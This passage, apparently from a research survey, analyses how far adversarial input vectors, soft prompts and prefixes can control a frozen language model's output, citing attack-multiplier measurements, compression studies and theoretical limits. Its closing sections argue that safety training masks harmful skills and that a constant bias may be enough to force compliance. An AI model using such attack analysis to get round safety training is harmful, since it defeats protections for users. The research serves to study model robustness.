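The constant $\kappa$, the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens per controlled input position. In Pythia-1.4b, $t_{\max}$ was 124 tokens with one vector, 262 with two, 511 with four and 910 with eight.

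Fort also weakened the attack by letting the attacker change only a fraction $f$ of the numbers in each vector, or by requiring the same perturbation to work in $n$ contexts at once, each with its own target. The law then becomes $t_{\max} = \kappa f a / n$. In Pythia-1.4b, when a single vector had to work in eight contexts, $t_{\max}$ was 17 tokens per context, or 134 in total, close to the 124 for one context.

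The vector can control output that isn't right next to it. In Pythia-70m, Fort put random tokens between the attacked vector and the target. Up to about 100 tokens made no visible difference, but 2,000 reduced $\kappa$ from about 24 to about 8.

At $t_{\max}$ the model gets only about half of the target tokens right, so Fort overstates the result by describing it as exact control, for example of about 119 tokens in Pythia-1.4b. For this model, the paper reports a $\kappa$ of 119 from the runs that varied only $a$ and $n$, and 128.4 when it includes the runs that varied $f$.

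#### Counting in bits

To compare models with vectors of different sizes, Fort divided the number of bits the attacker controls by the number of bits the attack fixes. A vector of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each has $dp$ bits. Dictating one token out of $V$ fixes $\log_2 V$ bits, so dictating $\kappa$ tokens fixes $\kappa \log_2 V$. The ratio is the attack resistance:

$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

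Pythia-70m has $d = 512$, $p = 16$ and $V = 50{,}304$, so one vector has 8,192 bits and one token has about 15.6. With $\kappa = 24.2$, the attacker fixes about 378 output bits, so $\chi$ is 21.7. The attacker uses about 21 numbers for each output token, while the hand-built model of Petrov and colleagues needs only one.

| Model | Numbers per vector ($d$) | Attack multiplier ($\kappa$) | Attack resistance ($\chi$) |
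|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

In Fort's geometric explanation, attacks succeed because the input space the attacker controls has enough dimensions compared with the output space. If $\chi$ is the same for all models, $\kappa$ should grow in proportion to $d$. Within the Pythia family, $\chi$ stays between 15 and 25 while the models grow fortyfold, which Fort takes as support.

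But vector size alone can't explain $\kappa$. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same vector size and vocabulary size, yet $\kappa$ is almost twice as large in Phi-1.5. Pythia-2.8b has wider vectors than Pythia-1.4b but a smaller $\kappa$. In some models, the number of tokens controlled is also only roughly proportional to $a$. In Phi-1, four vectors controlled 6.5 times as many tokens as one, while in Pythia-160m, eight vectors controlled only 5.3 times as many.

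### The same test with tokens

Fort ran a token attack on Pythia-70m for comparison. The context had 40 random tokens, and the attacker could replace the first $a$ of them. Starting at the first position, the attack tried all 50,304 tokens, kept the one that made the target most likely, and moved on to the next position.

A 50% success rate took about 11.7 replaced tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for a two-token target and 33.4 for a four-token target. Fort combined these results into a token attack multiplier of about 0.12, or roughly eight input tokens for each output token. A free vector in the same model controls about 24 output tokens, 200 times as many as one input token does.

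The difference is much smaller per bit. For a token attack the $\log_2 V$ terms cancel, so $\chi$ is $1/0.12$, or about 8.3, compared with 21.7 for vectors. If $\chi$ were the same for both attacks, the ratio of the multipliers would be

$$\frac{\kappa_{\text{token}}}{\kappa} = \frac{\log_2 V}{dp} = \frac{15.6}{8192} \approx 0.002$$

The measured ratio is $0.12/24.2$, or about 0.005, so a bit of token input is about 2.6 times as effective as a bit of vector input. Fort finds this unsurprising, because training exposes the model to tokens and never to arbitrary vectors.

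The figure of 0.12 is less certain than it looks. The estimates for the three target lengths were 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120, and Fort's average seems to give the most weight to the least precise estimate. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error, as is usual, gives 0.093 and raises $\chi$ to 10.7.

The weakness of the search matters more, because it chooses the first token while all the later ones are still random and never revises a choice. Shorter prompts that work may exist, so the measurement only shows that about eight input tokens per output token are enough. A model that copies text reliably needs little more than one input token per output token.

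Even with a perfect token search, though, one vector would control far more output than one token. For most random targets, $n$ input tokens can't exactly determine more than $n$ output tokens. Fort's criterion is more lenient because half the target may be wrong, but a similar counting argument still gives a limit of at most about 2.3 target tokens per input token. One vector in Pythia-70m controls ten times as many, and the 300-step search for that vector may also have missed a better one.

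### Fitting whole texts into one vector

Research on text compression has since produced larger numbers. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a model and optimised one input vector until the model reproduced a given text from it. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes a similar method, in which the vector is the embedding of a token added to the vocabulary.

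Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly. By this standard, one vector in Llama-3.1-8B could hold up to 1,568 tokens of text from books, or 792 tokens of random English words, which the model has little chance of guessing. The method worked equally well on fan fiction published after the models' release, so memorised training text doesn't explain the results.

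More vectors held more text, as Fort's law predicts. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from a single vector and 7,168 from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, which nearly filled its context window.

Newer models also make better use of each vector. Kuratov and colleagues compared the number of additional tokens a model predicts correctly because of the vector with the theoretical maximum, $dp/\log_2 V$. That ratio is $1/\chi$, where $\chi$ is Fort's attack resistance. On random words, $\chi$ is 13 to 15 for three Pythia models, but only 6.5 for Llama-3.2-1B and 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. All five values are slightly too low, because a dictionary word often spans several tokens and the later ones are easier to guess. Attack resistance therefore varies between models, and a single vector in a recent model controls more than Fort's figures for 2023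 models would suggest.

Pythia-2.8b is an exception in this work too, holding only 128 tokens of book text compared with 160 for Pythia-1.4b. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia models may be under-trained.

#### When 99% is not enough

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix a serious problem that the 99% threshold hides. Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens. When the model generates text on its own, an early mistake can change everything after it.

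Tarasov and colleagues found that most of the mistakes came at the first or second token, where they do the most damage. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.1% of tokens right with teacher forcing and 0.4% when it generated the text itself. In another set, accuracy fell from 99.96% to an average of 40%. Fort's test also supplies the correct preceding tokens, so the same caution applies to $t_{\max}$.

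To solve this, they build up the text gradually. They optimise the vector until the model reproduces the first token, then the first two, and so on, each time starting from the previous vector. They stop when the model can no longer reproduce the text perfectly within a fixed amount of optimisation. The text reproduced exactly under greedy decoding averages 1,438 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 430 for Pythia-1.4b.

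The table compares the number of tokens one vector controls in each experiment.

| Model | Random tokens, half right (Fort) | Random words, 99% right (Kuratov and colleagues) | Book text, 99% right (Kuratov and colleagues) | Book text, all right (Tarasov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 36 | 65 | 80 | not tested |
| Pythia-410m | 70 | 72 | 96 | not tested |
| Pythia-1.4b | 128 | 139 | 160 | 430 |
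| Llama-3.2-1B | not tested | 316 | 512 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not tested | 792 | 1,568 | 1,438 |

For Pythia-1.4b, the stricter criterion gave a much higher capacity on the same collection of books. The model hadn't changed, so the earlier search had almost certainly missed vectors that work. In another experiment, Tarasov and colleagues wrote the vector as $e = Wz + b$, where $z$ has only 256 numbers, and optimised $W$, $z$ and $b$ together. The ordinary search could have found any of the same vectors, yet this change raised SmolLM2-1.7B's capacity from 335 tokens to 957. All these capacities are lower bounds because a search can miss vectors that work, just as a failed token search doesn't prove a target unreachable.

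Capacity also depends on the layers that process the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them to repair the damage. Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 with all 36. They conclude that capacity always rises with depth, but SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24. The extra training or an easier search may explain the exception.

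### The ceiling for vectors

Vectors have a counting limit of their own, because computers store numbers with finite precision. Meyer and colleagues assume that a model can't distinguish two inputs if the numbers in them fall into the same small intervals of width $\varepsilon$, and that no number is larger than $r$ in size. The $m$ vectors of a soft prompt contain $dm$ numbers, so under greedy decoding they can lead to at most

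$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different outputs. There are $V^n$ strings of length $n$. Some strings of that length must therefore be out of reach once

$$n > \frac{d \ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}\, m$$

If each number can take $2^{16}$ distinguishable values, the threshold is $dp/\log_2 V$ tokens per vector, with $p = 16$. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has $d = 2{,}048$ numbers per vector and a vocabulary of $V = 128{,}256$ tokens, the threshold is about 1,931 tokens per vector. Fort's theory has the same form, with $\chi$ as the factor by which real models fall short of the limit.

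Control breaks down abruptly past the threshold because each additional token multiplies the number of possible strings by $V$, while the number of distinguishable soft prompts stays the same. The bound on the share of strings that soft prompts can reach therefore shrinks by a factor of $V$ per token.

Meyer and colleagues tested the prediction with one to five vectors and counted only exact matches under greedy decoding. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the success rate stayed high up to a certain target length and then dropped sharply, for both book text and random tokens. The length at which the success rate fell to half grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Fort's linear law therefore holds under a stricter test, at least over this range.

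The theoretical limit per vector was 8 to 20 times the limit measured on book text, depending on the model. Much of the gap comes from treating every possible vector as equally useful. When Meyer and colleagues accounted for the part of the space that embeddings occupy, and for some tokens being easier to produce than others, the factor fell to between 5 and 11.

They also derive a limit that holds for soft prompts of any length, under a stronger assumption about precision. This limit grows exponentially with $d$, so it is too high to matter in practice. As evidence for it, they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that copying failed suddenly on longer strings. But a limit that high doesn't predict failure at those lengths. The models may not have learned to copy strings longer than those in their training data.

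### Dictating an answer and eliciting one

Random strings are a worst case for an attacker, because the model's own predictions don't help produce them. Kuratov and colleagues measured how many bits of uncertainty about a text a vector removes from the model's predictions. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reduction was about 2,120 bits for books, 2,214 for fan fiction and 2,265 for random words. These amounts are similar, but ordinary prose needs fewer bits per token, so a vector can encode more tokens of it. An attacker who wants a harmful answer in ordinary English would therefore need less control per token than Fort's random targets require.

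An attacker who dictates an answer word for word must already know it, so making the model repeat it provides no new information. A harmful answer is useful to the attacker mainly if it draws on knowledge stored in the model, and the vectors in these experiments seem to damage the model's ability to use that knowledge. Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector before the text it encodes and had Llama-3.1-8B choose among four possible endings. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. On exam questions that required a written answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm.

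They traced the damage to the first few layers. When they prevented the model from attending to the vector there, its accuracy on the endings recovered, but it could no longer reproduce the text. A shared $W$ and $b$ also don't transfer to new passages. With $W$ and $b$ trained on 50 book passages, SmolLM2-1.7B could reproduce 742 tokens per passage. When Tarasov and colleagues kept $W$ and $b$ fixed and optimised only $z$ for new passages, the model reproduced about nine tokens.

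Getting a model to comply with a harmful request is much easier than making it produce one exact answer, because thousands of different answers may count as compliance. Suppose that one in a million two-token prompts made gpt-oss-20b comply with some request. There are about 40 billion such prompts, so about 40,000 of them would work, even though two tokens can dictate only a tiny fraction of all 500-token answers.

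## What can no prompt or prefix make a fixed model do?

Researchers have proved that some transformers can approximate any continuous function when given a suitable soft prompt, and that others cannot get even two examples right with a prompt of any length. These results are compatible because they concern models with different weights. To prove universality, researchers find a model that can approximate any function in some large class given the right prompt, whereas to prove a limit, they take a model as given and find a function that no prompt can make it compute.

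### Models that a prompt can turn to almost any task

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the first universality theorems. The theorem is about functions that take a sequence of $m$ vectors, each with $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and return a sequence of the same shape. The functions must be Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

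In the proof, Wang and colleagues round every number down to a multiple of $\delta$, which leaves $N = (1/\delta)^{dm}$ possible inputs, equally many outputs, and therefore $N^N$ possible functions. They number these functions and construct a transformer that reads a function's number from the soft prompt and returns that function's output for the given input. The prompt needs about $mN$ vectors to hold the number. The proof only requires that this transformer exist, and it would be far too large to build. For inputs of three vectors with two numbers each and $\delta = 0.1$, $N$ is a million, the prompt has three million vectors, and the construction allows for a number of layers that is about six million digits long.

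Later constructions are much smaller. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* uses eight layers and a shorter prompt by giving one layer a specially designed activation function. Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. They also bounded the prefix length needed for a given precision. For functions from sequences to sequences, the number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence length, according to the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025).

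Text is discrete, so theorems about continuous functions don't apply to it directly. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) shows that a single transformer of finite size can, with the right prompt, compute any computable function, meaning anything a computer program can calculate. The transformer acts as a general-purpose computer and the prompt as its program.

All these models need weights chosen for the purpose. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) removes this condition by using an untrained model with one attention layer and random weights.

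Their idea is to make attention carry out a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. Suppose we know a function's values $y_1, \dots, y_n$ at the points $x_1, \dots, x_n$. To estimate its value at a new point $x$, take an average of the known values in which nearby points count for more:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

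where $h$ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. An attention head also computes an average with exponential weights, so the $i$-th prompt vector only has to produce the right attention score and the value $y_i$. The exponent expands to

$$-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h^2} + \frac{x \cdot x_i}{h^2} - \frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2}$$

The first term is the same for every $i$ and cancels in the fraction. What remains is linear in $x$, apart from a constant, and so is an attention score. Each prompt vector therefore has to satisfy a handful of linear equations, and random weights almost always allow a solution. (The position of $x$ also attends to itself, which would spoil the average. Hsu and Lai add the same constant to all the prompt vectors' scores until this contribution is negligible.)

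The method needs many prompt vectors if the inputs vary in many ways. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension $d_X$ and the function is Lipschitz, the squared error with $n$ prompt vectors falls roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d_X)}$. Halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many vectors in one dimension and 64 times as many in ten.

| Result | Functions | Weights | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Lipschitz functions of sequences | built by hand, extremely deep | about $m(1/\delta)^{dm}$ free vectors |
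| Petrov and colleagues, second paper | continuous functions | specially chosen, as small as one head | a prefix whose length depends on the precision |
| *Ask, and it shall be given* | all computable functions | one specially built model | one prompt for each function |
| Hsu and Lai | Lipschitz and some rougher functions of one vector | random, one attention layer | $n$ free vectors, with the error rate above |

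Hsu and Lai show that a soft prompt can make a model compute a function it never learned. However, the prompt vectors must take particular values, which may not match any token's embedding, so the result doesn't extend to text. The result also assumes that each request is a single vector. When a request has several tokens, the way they attend to one another also matters, and a prefix has little influence over that.

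### A prefix cannot redirect attention

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov and colleagues derived a limit that holds for any weights. Take one attention head and one position $i$, and write $A_{ij}$ for the attention that $i$ pays to position $j$ of the request. Now put a single prefix vector at position 0, with key $k_0$ and value $v_0$. The softmax gets one more term in its denominator:

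$$A'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\exp(q_i \cdot k_0/\sqrt d) + \sum_{r} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt d)}$$

The numerator is the same as before. All the attention weights still have to add up to 1, so the request's positions share whatever the prefix leaves over:

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0})$$

Suppose the position of "is" in "The capital of France is" gives "France" a weight of 0.6 and "capital" a weight of 0.4. If the prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3 and 0.2. If it takes 90%, they become 0.06 and 0.04. "France" always gets 1.5 times as much attention as "capital", whatever vector the attacker chooses.

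Multiplying the weights by the values and adding them up gives the head's new output:

$$o'_i = A'_{i0}\, v_0 + (1 - A'_{i0})\, o_i$$

The prefix thus moves the old output $o_i$ towards the fixed vector $v_0$. The request affects how far the output moves, but not $v_0$ itself. If "France" has the value $(1,0)$ and "capital" has $(0,1)$, the head's output without a prefix is $(0.6, 0.4)$. With half of the attention on a prefix whose value is $(4,2)$, the output moves halfway to that value, to $(2.3, 1.2)$.

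Petrov and colleagues found that both equations held for an attention head in the first layer of LLaMA. The equations also apply to token prompts and soft prompts, which are special cases of prefixes, but only if the prefix hasn't already changed the request's own queries, keys and values. This condition is always met in the first layer.

A prefix of several vectors is more flexible because it pulls the output towards a weighted average of its values, and the weights depend on the query. It can therefore pull the outputs for different requests towards different points. Hsu and Lai's construction relies entirely on this flexibility, but prefixes produced by ordinary training seem to make little use of it. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 to classify emotions and found that in many layers the attention on each vector barely changed from one input to the next.

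Universality is possible despite the limit because the weights in the universal models of Petrov and colleagues already provide an attention pattern that works for every function. The prefix therefore doesn't have to change how the request's tokens attend to one another. A trained model has whatever patterns its training produced, and a new task may need different ones.

#### Two examples that no prompt can fit

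The pull towards a common point can make very simple tasks impossible. Suppose that two requests end in the same token, that an attention head's output at that token is 0 for the first request and 1 for the second, and that an attacker wants to swap these outputs. The last token has the same query in both requests, so it divides its attention among the prefix vectors in the same proportions, and the prefix pulls both outputs towards the same value. That value would have to be at least 1 to move the first output from 0 to 1 and at most 0 to move the second from 1 to 0, so no prefix can do both, no matter how many vectors it has.

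Wang and colleagues proved a more general version. For any single-layer transformer that meets some mild conditions, they can construct two examples with the same last token such that no soft prompt of any length fits both. They tested this with three such pairs and ten-dimensional vectors. Longer prompts reduced the error only up to a point, while fine-tuning the layer's MLP or applying a small LoRA update removed almost all of it.

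A second theorem shows that for every single-layer transformer and every $n$ smaller than $d$, there are $n$ examples that no prompt with fewer than $n$ vectors can fit. Any prompt that fits them therefore has at least $nd$ adjustable numbers. Wang and colleagues compare this minimum with LoRA, for which they calculate that around $(4n+1)d$ are enough. LoRA may need fewer than that, so the comparison doesn't establish that prompts need more adjustable numbers than LoRA.

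### Choosing a skill and learning a new one

To see what the attention limit means for a trained model, Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort ten digits, each from 0 to 7, in ascending order. It sorted 91% of the sequences entirely correctly. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 85% accuracy, while training a one-vector prefix gave 0%.

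The attention patterns show why. When the model writes the first digit of its answer, it attends to the smallest digits in the input, but a descending sort has to start with the largest. Fine-tuning reversed this pattern. The prefix only reduced attention to all the digits by the same proportion, so the model kept attending to the zeros.

Prefixes worked very well when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another one-layer model, with four heads, on four equally common tasks, which were sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated the task, so the model performed each one about a quarter of the time. With a one-vector prefix trained for one of the tasks, it did that task correctly 90% to 98% of the time. The model seems to compute all four solutions in parallel, in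 different parts of the residual stream, and the constant shift from the prefix is enough to select one.

Prefixes can also combine skills. In a model with 40 layers trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of 12 vectors made the model both sort a sequence and add one to each element with 93% accuracy, though it had never been trained on that combination. The same model got only 1% right when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, even though a transformer needs only two layers and two heads for this. The number of adjustable parameters didn't cause the failure, since in a four-layer version a LoRA update with exactly as many parameters as the prefix reached 92%, while the prefix reached 0%.

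The boundary between combining skills and learning new ones isn't sharp, however. In another test, the model had to keep only the digits that appeared at least a certain number of times. This also requires counting, yet prefixes of 100 vectors reached about 50% accuracy in models with 16 and 32 layers. Petrov and colleagues call this surprising and concede that combinations of skills may not fully explain which tasks a prefix can make a model do.

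### What changes in deeper layers

The attention limit holds exactly only in the first layer. Once a prefix changes one layer's outputs, the next layer computes its queries and keys from them, so its attention can change.

Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's output at position $i$ and let $t_i^\top H t_j$ be the second layer's attention score between $i$ and $j$, where the matrix $H$ combines the query and key weights. For simplicity, suppose the prefix takes the same share $\alpha$ of the attention at every position and has the value $\mu$. Then each $t_i$ becomes $(1-\alpha)t_i + \alpha\mu$, and the new score is

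$$(1-\alpha)^2\, t_i^\top H t_j + \alpha(1-\alpha)\, \mu^\top H t_j + c_i$$

where $c_i$ doesn't depend on $j$ and cancels in the softmax.

The middle term can change which token a position attends to more. Suppose position $i$ originally has a score of 2 for token A and 1 for token B, and the attacker picks $\mu$ so that $\mu^\top H t_j$ is 0 for A and 4 for B. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.5 for A and 1.25 for B, so the position now attends more to B.

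But the middle term doesn't depend on $i$, so it raises B's attention score by the same amount for every position. The term that matches particular positions with each other, $t_i^\top H t_j$, is only a scaled-down version of the original. Fine-tuning can change $H$ itself. The effects are much more complicated in a real model, which has MLPs and many more layers. Petrov and colleagues argue that prefixes probably remain less expressive than fine-tuning in real models, but they have no general proof.

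Wang and colleagues prove that a prompt can't make a deep model give exactly the same output for two different inputs if none of the model's attention blocks or MLPs can magnify a difference between inputs. This condition may fail when the prompt vectors are large. In LLaMA-7B, the prompt vectors grew steadily larger during training, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way around the restriction. Even where the theorem applies, it has little bearing on text, because two different output vectors can have the same most probable token.

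#### Why edits to the request's own positions escape

An attacker who edits activations can change them at the request's own positions, and then the derivation no longer applies. If the attacker adds a steering vector $s$ at every position before an attention layer, the score becomes

$$(t_i + s)^\top H (t_j + s) = t_i^\top H t_j + s^\top H t_j + c_i$$

The new term has the same form as the one from the prefix. The steering vector therefore redirects attention in the layer where a prefix can't, and it doesn't weaken the original scores.

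Edits that differ between positions can also change how attention is divided between tokens. In the example with "France" and "capital", raising the score of "capital" by $\ln 6$, or about 1.79, multiplies its unnormalized weight by six. The ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 becomes 0.6 to 2.4, so "capital" gets 80% of the attention.

Such edits could even make the ascending sorter sort in descending order. Wherever the model reads a digit $x$, the attacker replaces its activation with the one for $7 - x$, then converts the model's answer back in the same way. For the input 2, 6, 0, the model would sort 5, 1, 7 into 1, 5, 7, which converts back to 6, 2, 0. The model itself still sorts in ascending order with its original attention pattern.

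Petrov and colleagues' limit relies on a prefix's vectors not depending on the request. It doesn't cover token prompts or soft prompts placed after the request, because these attend to the request and carry information about it from the second layer on. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether such prompts are more expressive.

### Prompting a model that predicts coin flips

It's hard to know what the best possible prompt would achieve in a language model. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips, a task simple enough that they could calculate what the best prompt would achieve. Each training sequence had 100 flips of one coin, whose probability of heads was drawn at random between 0 and 1.

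The best predictor for such data follows Laplace's rule: after $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the probability of heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. A well-trained network comes close to this. Genewein and colleagues then tried to adapt such networks to other kinds of sequences, either with a six-position prefix or by changing the weights. There are only 64 sequences of six flips, so they could test every token prefix. They trained the soft prompts and the weights on sequences of 50 flips and tested them on sequences of 200. Their two networks were a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory.

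#### One coin

The first target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. With a soft prompt, both networks predicted its flips as well as someone who knows that probability. None of the 64 token prefixes achieved this.

Under Laplace's rule, a prefix with one head in six flips gives a predicted probability of $2/8$, or 0.25, which is near the target of 0.2. But six flips are little evidence of the coin's bias. If the next three flips are heads, the estimate rises to $5/11$, or 0.45, while someone who knows the bias would stay at 0.2. A prefix of 1,000 flips with 200 heads would fix this, since three more heads would move the estimate only from 0.201 to 0.203.

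Genewein and colleagues prove that a long enough token prefix always makes an ideal predictor nearly optimal on a single target task, provided the training data gave that task some probability. Tokens failed in the experiment because six of them carry too little evidence. The six-position soft prompt had the effect of a much longer text because it put the network into internal states that ordinary coin flips don't produce.

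#### Two coins

The second target was a mixture in which half of the sequences came from a coin with a 20% chance of heads and half from a coin with an 80% chance. The best predictor for this task gives a probability of heads that quickly approaches that of the actual coin. After six heads in ten flips, it gives 0.76, because the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other. Laplace's rule gives 0.58 for the same flips.

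No prefix reached the optimum on either network. Soft prompts improved the predictions, but even prompts of 25 vectors didn't make them optimal. Several kinds of weight tuning did reach the optimum, including LoRA and tuning all the weights on the transformer.

The reason lies in how evidence changes beliefs. The trained network starts out, in effect, with the belief that all coins are equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, Bayes' rule makes the plausibility of a coin with heads probability $\theta$ proportional to

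$$\theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}$$

This curve has a single peak, at $k/n$, which narrows as the sequence gets longer. To behave like the best predictor for the mixture, the network would need one peak at 0.2, another at 0.8 and nothing in between, which no sequence of flips can produce. A prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails doesn't help, because it puts the single peak at 0.5, the value for a fair coin.

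The obstacle therefore comes from the training data. If the network had trained only on coins with probabilities of heads of one third and two thirds, a prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails would have left both possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that treats its prefix as a program describing the desired mixture, so a prompt can make it behave like any mixture, though they consider this predictor artificial. Language models may be somewhat closer to it than a coin predictor is, because they learn from text that contains instructions and descriptions of tasks.

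The proof covers only token prefixes. A soft prompt gives the network vectors unlike any it received in training, and the network need not process them as evidence about a coin. The evidence that soft prompts fail on two coins is experimental and comes from a gradient-based search, repeated ten times, which may have missed vectors that work.

#### Networks without any training

Genewein and colleagues also gave soft prompts to networks with random weights. With prompts of six vectors, an untrained transformer predicted flips from random coins and from the two-coin mixture almost as well as the best possible predictor. The predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used to find the prompts. The other kinds of prefix were ineffective, and soft prompts did very little for an untrained LSTM.

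This may be consistent with the claim that prompts can only draw out existing skills, because even an untrained network can do part of the task. Predicting coin flips mostly requires counting how often the coin landed heads, and a random attention head that spreads its attention fairly evenly already computes an average over the flips. The prompt may only have to turn that average into a prediction. Hsu and Lai's theorem also suggests that attention is a useful computation even before training and that freely chosen vectors can exploit it. Limits based on what a model has learned are therefore less reliable for soft prompts than for text.

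### How many answers a prompt can fix

A limit on memory applies to every transformer, whatever its weights. Meyer and colleagues' count of distinguishable soft prompts also bounds how many different ways a soft prompt can make a model respond to a whole set of requests.

Suppose an attacker wants to force an arbitrary pattern of yes or no answers to $n$ requests. There are $2^n$ possible patterns. A vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most $2^{32{,}768}$ values. An attacker who controls one vector therefore can't force every pattern for more than 32,768 requests, and the limit with ten vectors is ten times as high. The limit per token is far lower, because a token in the model's vocabulary carries only about 17 bits.

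This limit also applies to universality theorems, which is why their prompts get longer as the required precision rises. It matters little for an attacker who wants the same kind of answer to every request, because "always answer yes" is a single pattern that a few tokens may be enough to produce.

### Do these limits protect a model?

Petrov and colleagues suggest that the limits of prefixes may benefit safety, because a prompt that can't teach a model new skills can't teach it new harmful ones either. By the same reasoning, the adversarial prompts that Zou and colleagues found in 2023 must have drawn on skills the models still had. Petrov and colleagues conclude that the safety training of the time masked undesirable skills instead of removing them.

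The four-task experiment is a simple analogy for this situation. A chat model with safety training can typically both refuse a request and answer it, much as the small transformer could sort in either direction. If the attention patterns for answering are still there, making the model answer doesn't require new ones. A constant bias towards one of the available behaviours may be enough, and the attention limit allows that.

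The limits offer more protection if the model lacks the skill altogether, for example because its developers kept certain material out of the training data. Even then, an attacker might combine harmless skills into a harmful one, as the prefix combined sorting with addition. It is also hard to show that a model lacks a skill. Petrov and colleagues suggest treating failed prefix-tuning as a sign that the skill is missing, but prefixes of 100 vectors partly succeeded at a counting task that looked out of reach. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody knows precisely what the largest models' training data covers, so it's hard to say which tasks would be new to them.

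The single-coin result is the least reassuring for a defender, because an attacker who wants a model to comply needs it to settle on one behaviour, not to keep a precise balance between two. A long enough token prompt can make an ideal predictor settle on any behaviour to which it gives nonzero probability. Real chat models are not ideal predictors, and their safety training is meant to keep them refusing in any context. But any protection would have to come from that training, since the limits on prompts don't rule out such an attack.

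## Can any text reproduce the internal state that an edit creates?

Text usually can't reproduce the internal state exactly. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, no prompt gives a model exactly the activations it has under steering. They treat this as a question about surjectivity, which means that a function's outputs cover the whole target space. Here the function $F$ takes a prompt and returns the activation at its last position after some layer, and the question is whether its outputs include the steered activations.

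A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it has finitely many possible prompts and no more natural states than prompts. (Without a maximum length, the prompts would still be countable.) In gpt-oss-20b, the activation at the first position can take only 201,088 values after any given layer, one for each token, and these are isolated points in a space of 2,880 dimensions. A steering vector moves the activation off one of these points, and another token can reproduce the result only if the activation lands exactly on that token's point. Longer prompts add more points, but a random point in the space still has probability zero of being one of them.

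The gaps come from the tokens, not from the layers. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers are surjective if their inputs can be any vectors. Each attention or MLP step in such a model normalises its input $x$, computes something from the normalised vector and adds the result to $x$:

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Normalisation keeps $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ within a fixed range, so $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is also bounded. Suppose, for example, that $x$ is a single number, the added term always lies between −3 and 3, and we want an output of 10. Then $g(7)$ is at most 10 and $g(13)$ is at least 10, so because $g$ is continuous, it must equal 10 for some $x$ from 7 to 13. The argument can be extended to vectors using topology.

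An attacker who chooses the input vectors at every position can therefore produce any steered state at a given layer. The result doesn't cover a soft prompt in front of a fixed request, because there the attacker can't choose the request's vectors.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

Mishra and colleagues build on a proof that language models are injective, by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, let

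$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights and $r$ is the final activation at the last position. The prompts collide, meaning they have the same final activation, exactly when $h$ is zero.

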